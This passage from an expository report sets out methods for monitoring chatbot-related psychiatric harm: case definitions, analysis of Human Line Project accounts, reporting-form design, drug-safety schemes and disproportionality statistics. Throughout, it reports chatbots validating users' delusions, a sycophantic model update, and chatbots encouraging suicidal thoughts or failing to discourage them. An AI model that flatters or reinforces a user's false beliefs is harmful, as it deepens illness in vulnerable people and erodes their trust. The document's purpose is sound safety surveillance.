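| Possible | The belief sounds delusional, but conviction is unclear | The reporter says that the chatbot agreed | The order is clear, but the dates are not |

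A case gets the lowest level it reaches in any column. Severity and certainty are independent, so a suicide known only from a newspaper may be grade 4 in severity but only "possible" in certainty.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, bizarre behaviour and confusion that came and went. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months, and some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Clinicians saw the delusions and the log contains the replies, so if the dates fit, this is a confirmed case. But she also had cold symptoms, a slight fever and a racing heart, and her doctors investigated extensively for physical illness.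 Confirming a case establishes only that events match the definition, not that the chatbot caused them.

A case definition also has to fit into a question with a numerical answer. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend a single sentence that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, the question could be how many probable or confirmed cases of grade 3 or above occur each year among adults in the top 1% of ChatGPT users by weekly hours.

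### The Human Line Project reports

The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed identifying details and passed the accounts to researchers at King's College London, who analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. The researchers discarded 52 of the 237 responses as duplicates, inappropriate or lacking in detail, leaving 95 first-hand accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, mostly from relatives and partners.

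Clinicians working in pairs found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital, 31 had lost a job and four had died by suicide.

Of the 102 accounts that described delusions, 50 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Only these 50 could meet the definition above, if the timing also fits. None could be a confirmed case, because the researchers could not check diagnoses. The other 52 would need follow-up before being excluded, because a relative who does not mention the chatbot's replies may never have seen them.

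The clinicians often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. Before a third rater settled the differences, the pairs had given the same answer for 70.8% of accounts. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For delusions, κ was 0.52, which is moderate and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39% of accounts. Correcting for chance matters most for rare features. The pairs agreed about harm to others on 93.5% of accounts, but κ was only 0.27 because in most of those accounts neither rater found any.

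Agreement was better on concrete events, such as loss of sleep (κ = 0.80) and admission to hospital (κ = 0.74), than on judgements. Delusion reinforcement depends on two of the harder judgements, whether there was a delusion and whether the chatbot validated it (κ = 0.52 for both). The researchers note that the accounts were short and did not always describe how firmly the person held the belief. A form could ask directly what happened when somebody challenged the belief.

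The researchers coded use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or included repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours. The 42 accounts that qualified describe far heavier use than any in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

### Why users and relatives report different things

The two groups gave very different accounts:

| Feature coded as present | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
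|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Intensive use | 15% | 31% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% |

Insight is a person's awareness that their beliefs may be symptoms of an illness. Someone who has lost insight and believes that a chatbot is a god does not recognize the belief as a delusion, so they see no harm to report. Users who write in are therefore more likely to have kept some insight or regained it. All eight recoveries were in first-hand accounts.

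The researchers also suggest that relatives may write about more severe or conspicuous cases. Relationship breakdown was far more common in relatives' accounts (48%, compared with 19%). But hospital admissions were almost equally common in both groups, as were involuntary admissions (9% and 8%), so severity is unlikely to explain the whole difference in insight. The two groups mostly describe different people, so the figures cannot show how often a user and a relative would disagree about the same episode.

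Other differences come from the form. Relatives had to answer a multiple-choice question about isolation, which helps to explain the 84%. They had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% is almost certainly too low. They also had a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Coders found a belief in AI consciousness in 46% of relatives' accounts and 17% of users' accounts, and that question may partly explain why this belief was the most common theme.

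This is a problem for a company that relies on a report button inside its app. Suppose that 100 users develop delusions and 60 of them lose insight. If 1% of those 60 press the button and 20% of the other 40 do, the company receives about nine reports. If an update then makes the delusions worse, so that 90 of the 100 lose insight, the company receives about three reports, a drop of two-thirds caused by the harm becoming more severe.

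A button is still worth having, because it is inexpensive and can attach the model version and settings automatically. But the company also needs a form that relatives and clinicians can find and submit without an account, and that reveals nothing about the user's conversations. The company could also invite users to report some weeks after a period of very heavy use, when some may have regained insight. A patient, her mother and her psychiatrist may all report the same episode, so staff have to match reports by age, product and dates before they count cases.

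### What a report should contain

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | User, relative, clinician or other; what they saw themselves; contact details | Allows for differences in insight and makes follow-up possible |
| Belief | What the person believed and how they reacted to contrary evidence | Separates a delusion from an odd opinion |
| Product and model version | Product, model name if visible, dates and times of important conversations | Lets the company look up the version and hidden instructions in use |
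| Memory setting | On, off or unknown; stored items about the belief | Memory can carry a belief into new conversations |
| Hours of use | Weekly hours in the month before the first symptoms; longest session; night use | Places the person in a band before illness could raise their use |
| Onset date | First change noticed, and when the belief became firm | Shows what came first |
| Prior illness | Earlier psychosis, mania or other diagnoses; medicines, drugs and recent sleep loss | Points to other explanations |
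| Outcome | Care received, losses, recovery or continuing symptoms | Determines the severity grade |
| Chat logs | An export of the relevant conversations, if the user consents | Can raise a case from probable to confirmed |

Every question needs separate answers for "no" and "don't know", and the database should mark questions missing from a given version of the form. Otherwise the gap between 55% and 9% for earlier diagnoses would look like a real difference between patients.

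*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) lists further risk factors that a form could cover, including childhood trauma, cannabis use, social isolation and solitary or night-time chatbot use. But a distressed parent may abandon a form with 40 questions, so it is better to require only the reporter, product, belief, outcome and approximate onset, and to collect the rest in a follow-up call for cases of grade 3 or 4.

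The model version is the field reporters are least able to fill in. A date and time can substitute for it only if the company keeps a record of which version it was running and is willing to look it up. Chat logs are the most valuable field and the most intrusive, since they may contain a user's medical history and secrets about other people. If the user is an adult, consent to share the logs should come from them, not from a relative who found the chats. If the user is too ill to decide, the relative can describe the chatbot's replies, and the reviewer can ask for the log after the user recovers.

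### How drug schemes take reports, and how they might take them for AI

The UK's Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines and incidents with medical devices. Anyone who suspects a problem can file a report, according to the government's page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device*. In November 2026, the MHRA asked patients, parents and carers, as well as professionals, to file Yellow Cards (MHRA, 2026). The government's page invites reports of injuries and near-injuries from devices, including those caused by misuse or unclear instructions. It would be useful to accept such reports about chatbots too, because a company may be tempted to classify a 12-hour conversation about secret messages as misuse. In the US, drug manufacturers must send reports to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients.

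Yellow Card already covers AI products that qualify as medical devices. Many clinicians do not know this, according to evidence given to the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare and summarised by the law firm Browne Jacobson (*AI in healthcare*). People who gave evidence also complained of underreporting and inconsistent practice between settings (HTN, *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). The commission has since recommended improving Yellow Card and clarifying when software counts as a medical device (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations in October 2026 (Bone, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, 2026).

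The details are still open. In its *Patient safety essay competition* (2026), the MHRA asks medical and pharmacy students for practical ways to improve Yellow Card reports about AI devices. In late November the agency also announced a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing programme) to explore how to evaluate safety measures in digital mental health products (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

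These reforms concern medical devices, but most of the published cases do not involve one. The MHRA's 2025 report gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of a risk that manufacturers should report. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can have the same incident without being a device manufacturer. In April 2026, Reiter noted in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that harmful incidents with chatbots carried no reporting duty comparable to the one for medicines and devices, and he suggested extending existing product-safety schemes to them.

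Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make the fullest proposal for a new scheme in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, which reviews reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and cybersecurity. They list six things a scheme's designers must specify: which events to report, what information to give, who reports, how quickly, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend that developers be required to report a short list of severe, narrowly defined events, and that users and others be able to report anything else voluntarily.

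Gailmard and colleagues want the compulsory list to start narrow because vague criteria flood an agency with trivial reports that hide the serious ones. For delusion reinforcement, a developer might have to report every probable or confirmed case of grade 3 or 4. Deadlines in other fields are short. Operators of critical infrastructure in the US will have 72 hours to report a major cyber incident once a pending rule takes effect, and developers of automated cars have had to report some crashes within a day. Gailmard and colleagues also favour legal protection for those who report promptly and honestly. For example, pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA's aviation reporting scheme can avoid suspension of their licences.

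A narrow list can include only harms that someone has already described. In 2022, few people would have thought to list a user's belief that the chatbot had chosen him to save the world. New harms would have to come in through voluntary reports, so an agency that reads only compulsory reports will miss them. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that people can report only what they recognise. Developers see conversations but not diagnoses, and a rule that applies once they become aware of a case gives them a reason not to look. Relatives and psychiatrists would therefore have to supply much of the evidence on severe cases even under a compulsory scheme.

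### Underreporting and publicity

Voluntary reporting schemes miss most harms. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports a scheme had received with a fuller count of side effects. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

There is no good reason to assume those figures apply to chatbots. If they did, each report would stand for about 17 cases, with a range of about six to 50, and the 50 Human Line accounts of delusions with validation would represent roughly 280 to 2,500 people. Chatbot harms may be reported less often than drug side effects, because doctors know about drug reporting schemes and often suspect the drug, whereas most people have never heard of the Human Line Project, as Reiter points out. People who don't recognize that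 they are deluded are even less likely to report. But few drug side effects have had as much press coverage as "AI psychosis", which could make reports more likely.

Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports even when the product is no more dangerous than before. In 2007 the maker of New Zealand's main brand of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance but not the hormone. The country had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years. After alarming news coverage, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described in the *BMJ* in 2009. The patients' symptoms were real, but tests found nothing wrong with the tablets. A chatbot update could produce a similar surge in reports, since users immediately notice changes in how it talks and discuss them online.

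A reporting scheme's opening and closing dates can also create a false peak in onsets. This may help explain why most of the dated onsets in the Human Line accounts fall between April and September 2025, around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The form was open only from August 2025 to early February 2026. If the same number of people fell ill every month and each reported between one and six months later, with every delay equally likely, everyone who fell ill in July would report while the form was open, compared with half of those who fell ill in April or October and one in six of those who fell ill in February or December. Under these assumptions, 75% of the reported onsets would fall between April and September even though the rate of illness was constant. The real delays are unknown, so the update may still have contributed, but the cluster is weak evidence that it did.

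A scheme can reduce these problems by recording both the date of onset and the date of the report, asking reporters how they heard of the scheme, and accepting reports continuously. If a surge in reports after a news story consists mainly of old cases, publicity probably caused it. If it consists of new cases that began after a particular update, and the reporters did not know about the update, it should be investigated urgently. The statistical tests in the next section also require this information.

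### Counting cases from the news

Journalists find cases that no reporting scheme receives, but select them differently. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News and found 71 articles about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 (57%) reported a suicide and 12 reported a psychiatric admission. In the Human Line accounts, suicides made up 2%. Neither figure measures how often chatbot-related harm ends in suicide. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit gives reporters documents and named people, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a suit. The search terms also included "suicide" several times.

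Their percentages describe articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The definition above is also hard to apply to these articles, because only one relied mainly on police or medical records, and only four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. Intensity of use was unknown in 31 of the 61 articles with coded data, so the people in those articles can't be assigned to a band. The chat logs and screenshots in 34 articles are more useful, although a family or a lawyer usually chose which pages to show.

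Incident databases gather such stories continuously. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-governmental group, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in an American user, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to estimate how many such conversations each entry in the AI Incident Database described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

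Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 concerned individual people. In the OECD monitor, the researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case with a harm count of one remained for 2024, and three cases with a combined harm count of four remained for 2025. The increase in harm was therefore fourfold or more than 5,000-fold, depending on the database and the counting rules.

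The researchers then made a second estimate, using usage figures instead of news reports. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all American chatbot users and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published rates of unsatisfactory replies from successive models to estimate that 2.4 million of these conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose, but the share of these conversations that were harmful fell from about 60% to 33%.

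This is the most useful part of the exercise, because a raw count could not have shown that exposure and harm per conversation were moving in opposite directions. The estimates are fragile, however. They assume that every company's chatbot performs like OpenAI's, and the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI had classed as challenging, so they may be too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data could not settle the direction. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. That argument does not apply to counts taken from the news, because press interest in chatbots and suicide changed substantially between 2024 and 2025.

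### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of reports that a scheme receives depends on three quantities:

reports = number of users × risk of harm × share of cases reported

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and the scheme receives 100 reports in a year. The risk could be 0.1% with one case in ten reported, or 1% with one case in 100 reported. Both situations produce the same number of reports, but 1,000 users are harmed in the first and 10,000 in the second. Gailmard and colleagues make the related point that the size of a risk cannot be judged from reports without usage figures. Usage figures would supply the number of users, but the share of cases reported would still be unknown.

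Comparing heavy users with everyone else can still mislead, because the share of cases reported may differ between the two groups. If the risk is 0.1% for everybody, then among a million users, the top 1% by hours per week contains 10,000 people and ten cases, and the other 990,000 people include 990 cases. If relatives report 20% of the cases among heavy users, because 14 hours a day at a screen is hard to miss, and 2% of the rest, the scheme receives two reports from the top 1% and about 20 from everyone else. Heavy users would then appear to have ten times the risk per person. The bias could also run the other way, since a heavy user who has cut off family and friends may have nobody left to notice a problem.

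## Testing reports for disproportion

Disproportionality analysis compares reports about one product with reports about other products. It can therefore identify a chatbot that deserves a closer look even though nobody knows what share of cases is reported or how many people the chatbot has harmed.

### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report in a database by product and by harm. Here is an invented example:

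| | Delusion reports | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | *a* = 60 | *b* = 440 | 500 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 40 | *d* = 960 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of X's reports that concern delusions by the same share for the other products:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.12 / 0.04 = 3.0

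The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (60 × 960) / (440 × 40) ≈ 3.3

Its 95% confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary by chance:

exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

The square root is 0.212, so the interval runs from about 2.2 to 5.0. The two small cells, 60 and 40, account for 93% of the sum under the root, so collecting thousands more reports of other harms would barely narrow the interval.

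The information component (IC) compares the number of delusion reports for X with the number expected if product and harm were unrelated. Delusions make up 100 of the 1,500 reports in the whole database, so among X's 500 reports the expected number *E* is 500 × 100 / 1,500, or 33.3. *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity*, a study of side effects of weight-loss drugs, gives the usual formula:

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(60.5 / 33.8) ≈ 0.84

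An IC of 0 means the count is as expected, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports. An IC of 0.84 means there were about 1.8 times as many reports as expected. This ratio is lower than the PRR of 3.0 because the expected number is based on the whole database, including X's own reports.

### Small counts and thresholds

The 0.5 added to each count in the IC formula pulls estimates based on few reports towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose a database contains 1,000 pairings of a product with a harm, each with an expected count of 0.1. By chance, about 95 pairings will have at least one report, and each of those will have at least ten times the expected number. Shrinkage removes many false alarms by reducing the ratio for one report against 0.1 expected from 10 to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. The ratio for 100 reports against 10 expected falls only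 from 10 to 9.6, so well-supported estimates barely change.

Analysts raise a signal when a measure passes a threshold set in advance. The thresholds in this table are common in drug safety research, and *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, a study of cancer drugs, uses all of them except the minimum count for the PRR:

| Measure | Common threshold | Product X |
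|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and at least three reports | 3.0, with chi-squared 34 and 60 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least three reports | 2.2, with 60 reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | About 0.4 |

Chi-squared measures how far the whole table departs from what chance would produce. Product X meets every criterion for a signal. If only three of its 25 reports described delusions, its PRR would still be 3.0, but the interval for its ROR would run from 0.9 to 11, which would not count as a signal under the ROR rule.

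These cut-offs are conventions. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* notes that no standard is universally accepted. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methods guide, gives a minimum of five reports as an alternative to three. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of ratio. It recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a product that raises a risk only modestly may never reach a high ratio.

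A company should read the first report of a death without waiting for a third. The European Medicines Agency has staff review certain medical events regardless of the statistics, and a chatbot scheme could do the same for deaths and other grade 4 cases.

### What the ratio responds to

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about delusions and product X, prompting 90 more people to report delusions that they or their relatives had already experienced. X now has 150 delusion reports among 590, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to about 6.4 although the chatbot has harmed nobody new. The ROR rises to 8.2, with an interval from 5.7 to 11.8 that excludes the earlier estimate. The interval accounts for chance but not for a change in who reports, so even a narrow interval doesn't rule out publicity as the cause of the rise.

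Publicity distorts the PRR less when it brings in more reports of every kind. If all of X's reports doubled, X would have 120 delusion reports among 1,000, and its PRR would still be 3.0.

Market share cancels out in the same way. A chatbot with ten times as many users should receive ten times as many reports of every harm, so the share that concern delusions stays the same. In general, if we compare X with the other products,

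ROR = (relative risk of delusions / relative risk of other harms) × (relative reporting of delusions / relative reporting of other harms)

This formula includes the risk of other harms but not the number of users. Suppose X's maker corrects factual errors, which halves X's other harms and reduces *b* from 440 to 220. The ROR for delusions then doubles to 6.5, although X has become safer overall and is no more likely to reinforce a delusion.

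A different mix of users can also create a ratio out of nothing. Suppose that delusions make up 12% of reports from young adults and 3% of reports from older people, whichever chatbot they use:

| | Young adults: delusions / all reports | Older users: delusions / all reports | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 48 / 400 (12%) | 3 / 100 (3%) | 51 / 500 (10.2%) |
| Other chatbots | 24 / 200 (12%) | 24 / 800 (3%) | 48 / 1,000 (4.8%) |

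The PRR is 1.0 within each age group but 2.1 overall, which passes the usual threshold. The difference arises only because X's reports come mostly from young adults. Running the analysis separately within each group corrects for this. In large international drug databases, this method finds more true side effects with fewer false alarms, according to the European Medicines Agency, and age and region are among the most useful ways to divide the reports. Small databases may not benefit, because dividing them leaves too few cases in each group.

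### Choosing what to compare

In a drug database the product is usually the obvious thing to test. With chatbots, the analyst has to decide what plays the part of the drug:

| What plays the part of the drug | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | Other chatbots | A harm common to all of them gives a ratio near 1 |
| All chatbots | Search engines, social media and games | News coverage may lead people to suspect only chatbots |
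| A model version | The previous version of the same chatbot | Few reporters know the version |
| Memory switched on | Memory switched off, same version | Users choose the setting, and most may keep the default |
| The top 1% of users by weekly hours | Other users of the same chatbot | Illness may increase use |

Standard disproportionality analysis compares a drug with all other drugs in the database and assumes that most of them do not cause the event. This assumption may not hold for chatbots. If every chatbot reinforces delusions to the same extent, delusions will make up the same share of reports for each one, and an analysis of chatbot reports alone will not flag any product. To detect a harm common to all chatbots, the scheme must also collect reports about other kinds of product.

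Drug researchers often run both comparisons. *A risk of serious anaphylatic reactions to asthma biologics* compared each asthma drug with all other drugs and then only with other drugs of the same type (monoclonal antibodies), because severe allergic reactions to that type were already well known. The first comparison can show a problem with the type, and the second can show which drugs of that type are worse.

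A narrower comparison can also make the users more alike. Omachonu and colleagues discuss an analysis of 962 reports about esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other treatments have not relieved. Compared with all other drugs, esketamine had an ROR of 24 for suicidal ideation and 5.75 for completed suicide. But people with severe depression have a high risk of suicide whatever they take. When the analysts compared esketamine with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signals for attempted and completed suicide disappeared, but the signal for suicidal and self-injurious thoughts remained. Similarly, a companion chatbot that attracts isolated people may look dangerous when compared with a coding assistant but not when compared with another companion chatbot. Neither result would settle whether companion chatbots cause harm, because the first could reflect differences between the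 users and the second could hide a harm that both products cause.

The best comparison for an updated chatbot is usually its previous version. *PDL1 inhibitors may be associated with a lower risk of allograft rejection* used a similar approach within one family of cancer drugs, comparing how often reports for three subgroups mentioned rejection of a transplanted organ. Two versions of a chatbot share a brand name and many users, which removes some differences in reporting, but publicity about the newer version can still affect reports. The cleanest design would use a gradual rollout, in which the company randomly assigns accounts to the old or new version and both groups see the same news. Analysts should then assign each case to the version in use when the harm began, not when the report arrived.

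The effect of memory is harder to isolate because people who turn it off may also be more cautious or use the chatbot less. An analyst could compare the two settings within each band of weekly use, but only if reports record both the setting and the amount of use. Without that comparison, a high ratio for memory might only mean that heavy users keep it on.

### What the database must contain

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of chatbot harms, and there is little data to run one on. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that collects individuals' reports about a particular AI system and analyses them together. They point out that the sycophantic GPT-4o update drew attention because users complained about it on social media, which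 works best for problems likely to go viral. Incident databases are not a substitute, since the one that Mengesha and colleagues searched contained only a handful of individual self-harm cases.

A larger collection of delusion reports would not be enough either. Suppose it held 60 delusion reports about X, 40 about other chatbots, and no reports of other harms. Delusions would make up 100% of the reports for both X and the other chatbots, so the PRR would be 1 whatever the true risk. The ROR would be undefined because *b* and *d* would both be zero. X's 60% of the reports might reflect only its market share.

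The database therefore needs reports of unrelated harms, such as dangerous medical advice, leaks of private information and help with fraud. A scheme limited to psychological harm, like the Human Line Project's form, gives a poor comparison because delusions, mania and emotional dependence may rise and fall together. But including every customer complaint would let billing errors and outages change the result. If 500 people complained about an outage at X, the share of X's reports that involve delusions would fall from 12% to 6%, and its PRR would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. The operator should decide in advance which complaints count as harms.

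The signal of a real harm can disappear when another harm dominates the reports, an effect called masking. Suppose a campaign prompts 1,000 reports of emotional dependence on X. X's 60 delusion reports now make up 4% of its 1,500 reports, the same share as for other chatbots, so the PRR falls from 3.0 to 1.0 even though nothing about the delusions has changed.

Reports about a rival can have the same effect. If a news story prompts 80 more delusion reports about another chatbot, the comparison group contains 120 delusion reports out of 1,080, or 11.1%, and X's PRR falls to 1.08. A scandal at one company could hide a similar problem at another. Analysts can check for masking by removing the dominant harm or product and recalculating. This is harder for chatbots than for drugs because a few products have most of the users. Without ChatGPT, the comparison group might be too small for a stable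 PRR.

### Testing groups as reports arrive

A different test compares the people who report with the people who use the product, so it can run on a database that contains only one harm. It comes from Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, who wanted to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. For each group, the analyst needs its share of all users, μ⁰, and follows its share of reports, μ. The test asks whether

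μ > βμ⁰

where β is the amount of over-representation that the analyst will tolerate. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that the group supplies more than 20% of reports.

Dai and colleagues assume that the analyst knows each group's share of users. The basic version of their test also assumes that reports arrive independently of each other and that the mix of people reporting does not change. Inferring harm from reports requires a further assumption about reporting behaviour. If the number of reports per case in a group is at most *b* times the average for all users, and the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β, then its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. If β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The test cannot estimate *b*, so the analyst must justify it with other evidence.

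A conventional test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so someone who runs it after every report will almost certainly get one eventually. Dai and colleagues instead limit the chance of a false alarm across all the checks, however many there are.

Their preferred version works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly βμ⁰. After each report, the analyst multiplies the current wealth by

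1 + λ(*x* − βμ⁰)

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the group is not over-represented by more than β, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore grounds for an alarm. An analyst who tests *k* groups at once raises the target to $20*k*, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

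Dai and colleagues also tried two tests that count a group's reports and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the group's permitted share by a margin that allows for chance. The strict test controls false alarms at every sample size. The fast test uses a smaller margin, but its control of false alarms is only approximate when there are few reports.

The researchers first applied all three versions to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the US. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, assuming that no group filed false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. They allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. Every version correctly identified young men first. The betting test identified them after 61 reports, which had arrived by 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The researchers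 ran these tests in retrospect and already knew which side effect to look for, because doctors' case reports had raised suspicion of myocarditis in early 2021.

Their second experiment was harder. They took 183,000 mortgage applications that three large US lenders had denied in 2019 and counted a denial as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They then simulated who would complain, and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age:

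| Test | Reports before flagging men aged 18–29 (vaccine, β = 2) | Average reports before the first alarm (mortgages, β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast count | 34 | 85 |
| Betting | 61 | 638 |
| Strict count | 69 | 2,002 |

The mortgage figures are based on the assumption that financially healthier applicants were more likely to complain. On average, the first group the betting test flagged had 1.7 times the average risk of harm. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed from 638 to more than 16,000, so the researchers suggest starting with a low β and repeating the test with higher values. Repeating the test this way does not invalidate the result.

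The experiment also shows that differences in reporting behaviour can make the test flag groups with hardly any excess risk. In one simulation, applicants in worse financial health complained more often, although their denials did not count as harm. With β at 1.6, the groups that the fast count flagged first were over-represented among the reports, but their average relative risk was only 1.05.

### Applying the test to heavy users

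This method suits use bands because their share of users is known by definition. For the top 1% of users by weekly hours, μ⁰ is 0.01. With β = 2, the test measures evidence that these users supply more than 2% of delusion reports. If the analyst always makes the largest bet the method allows (λ = 1), each report from one of them multiplies the imaginary wealth by 1.98, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.98.

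In the earlier invented patterns of harm, the top 1% of users had 60% of cases in the concentrated pattern and 5% in the spread-out one. If people report all cases equally often, the betting test would reach $20 after about eight reports in the concentrated pattern and about 200 in the spread-out one. Testing ten groups instead of one would raise the target to $200, but the reports needed would rise only to about 13 and 350. Even with one group, the strict count test would need almost 4,800 reports to detect the spread-out pattern, because its margin for chance is far too wide for a group this small.

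A larger band is easier to test. If the top 10% of users supplied 50% of reports, they would be over-represented fivefold, just like the top 1% in the spread-out pattern, but the betting test would need about 16 reports instead of 200. A company should therefore test several bands, and account for the number of bands tested when setting the target.

Unequal reporting is a greater danger than chance. Suppose again that everyone has the same risk, but relatives report 20% of cases among the top 1% and 2% among everyone else. Heavy users would supply about 9% of reports, and a test with β at 2 would eventually flag them. They would have about 9.2 times as many reports per case as the average for all users, so *b* is 9.2. To show that heavy users' risk is at least twice the average, the analyst would need to set β at about 18 and find that they supply more than 18% of reports. The concentrated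 pattern would still pass this stricter test after about 11 reports.

Disproportionality analysis is a useful check that compares the share of delusions among heavy users' reports with the share among other users' reports. If relatives of heavy users are ten times as likely to report every kind of harm, the extra reporting cancels out. But the comparison is still biased if people are especially likely to report delusions in heavy users, which is plausible after so many news stories about very long conversations.

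The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If the top 1% of users account for 15% of all hours of conversation, they would account for about 15% of cases even if every hour carried the same risk. Using their 1% share of users as μ⁰ tests whether heavy users are at greater risk, while using their 15% share of hours tests whether each hour of their use carries more risk. Both tests are useful, but a company deciding whether to intervene late in long conversations needs the second.

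The groups could also be model versions rather than bands, much as Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine to find manufacturing faults. The company would have to disclose how many people used each version and when. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) identifies this kind of exposure data, along with better timestamps, as necessary for monitoring AI harms accurately.

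To test for disproportion among heavy users, each report must also place the person in a band by hours of use, which relatives can rarely do without the company's records. If those hours were recorded after the first symptoms, the test could raise an alarm even if the chatbot had harmed nobody, because enough people may have used it more as a result of their illness.

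## Watching clinics and health records

A clinician can ask a patient how many hours they spent with a chatbot before their first symptoms, and can sometimes read the conversations. Staff at a sentinel site would do this for every new patient. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on chatbot harms from a network of such sites. The two main clinical studies, from Denmark and Tennessee, searched notes that staff had written for other purposes.

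### Choosing the sites

People with new delusions reach different services at different stages:

| Service | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis clinic, a specialist team for first episodes | Long assessments, often with relatives present | People who recover quickly or never get a referral |
| Psychiatric emergency department | Severe cases soon after they begin, including mania | Detail, because interviews are short and patients may be too ill to answer |
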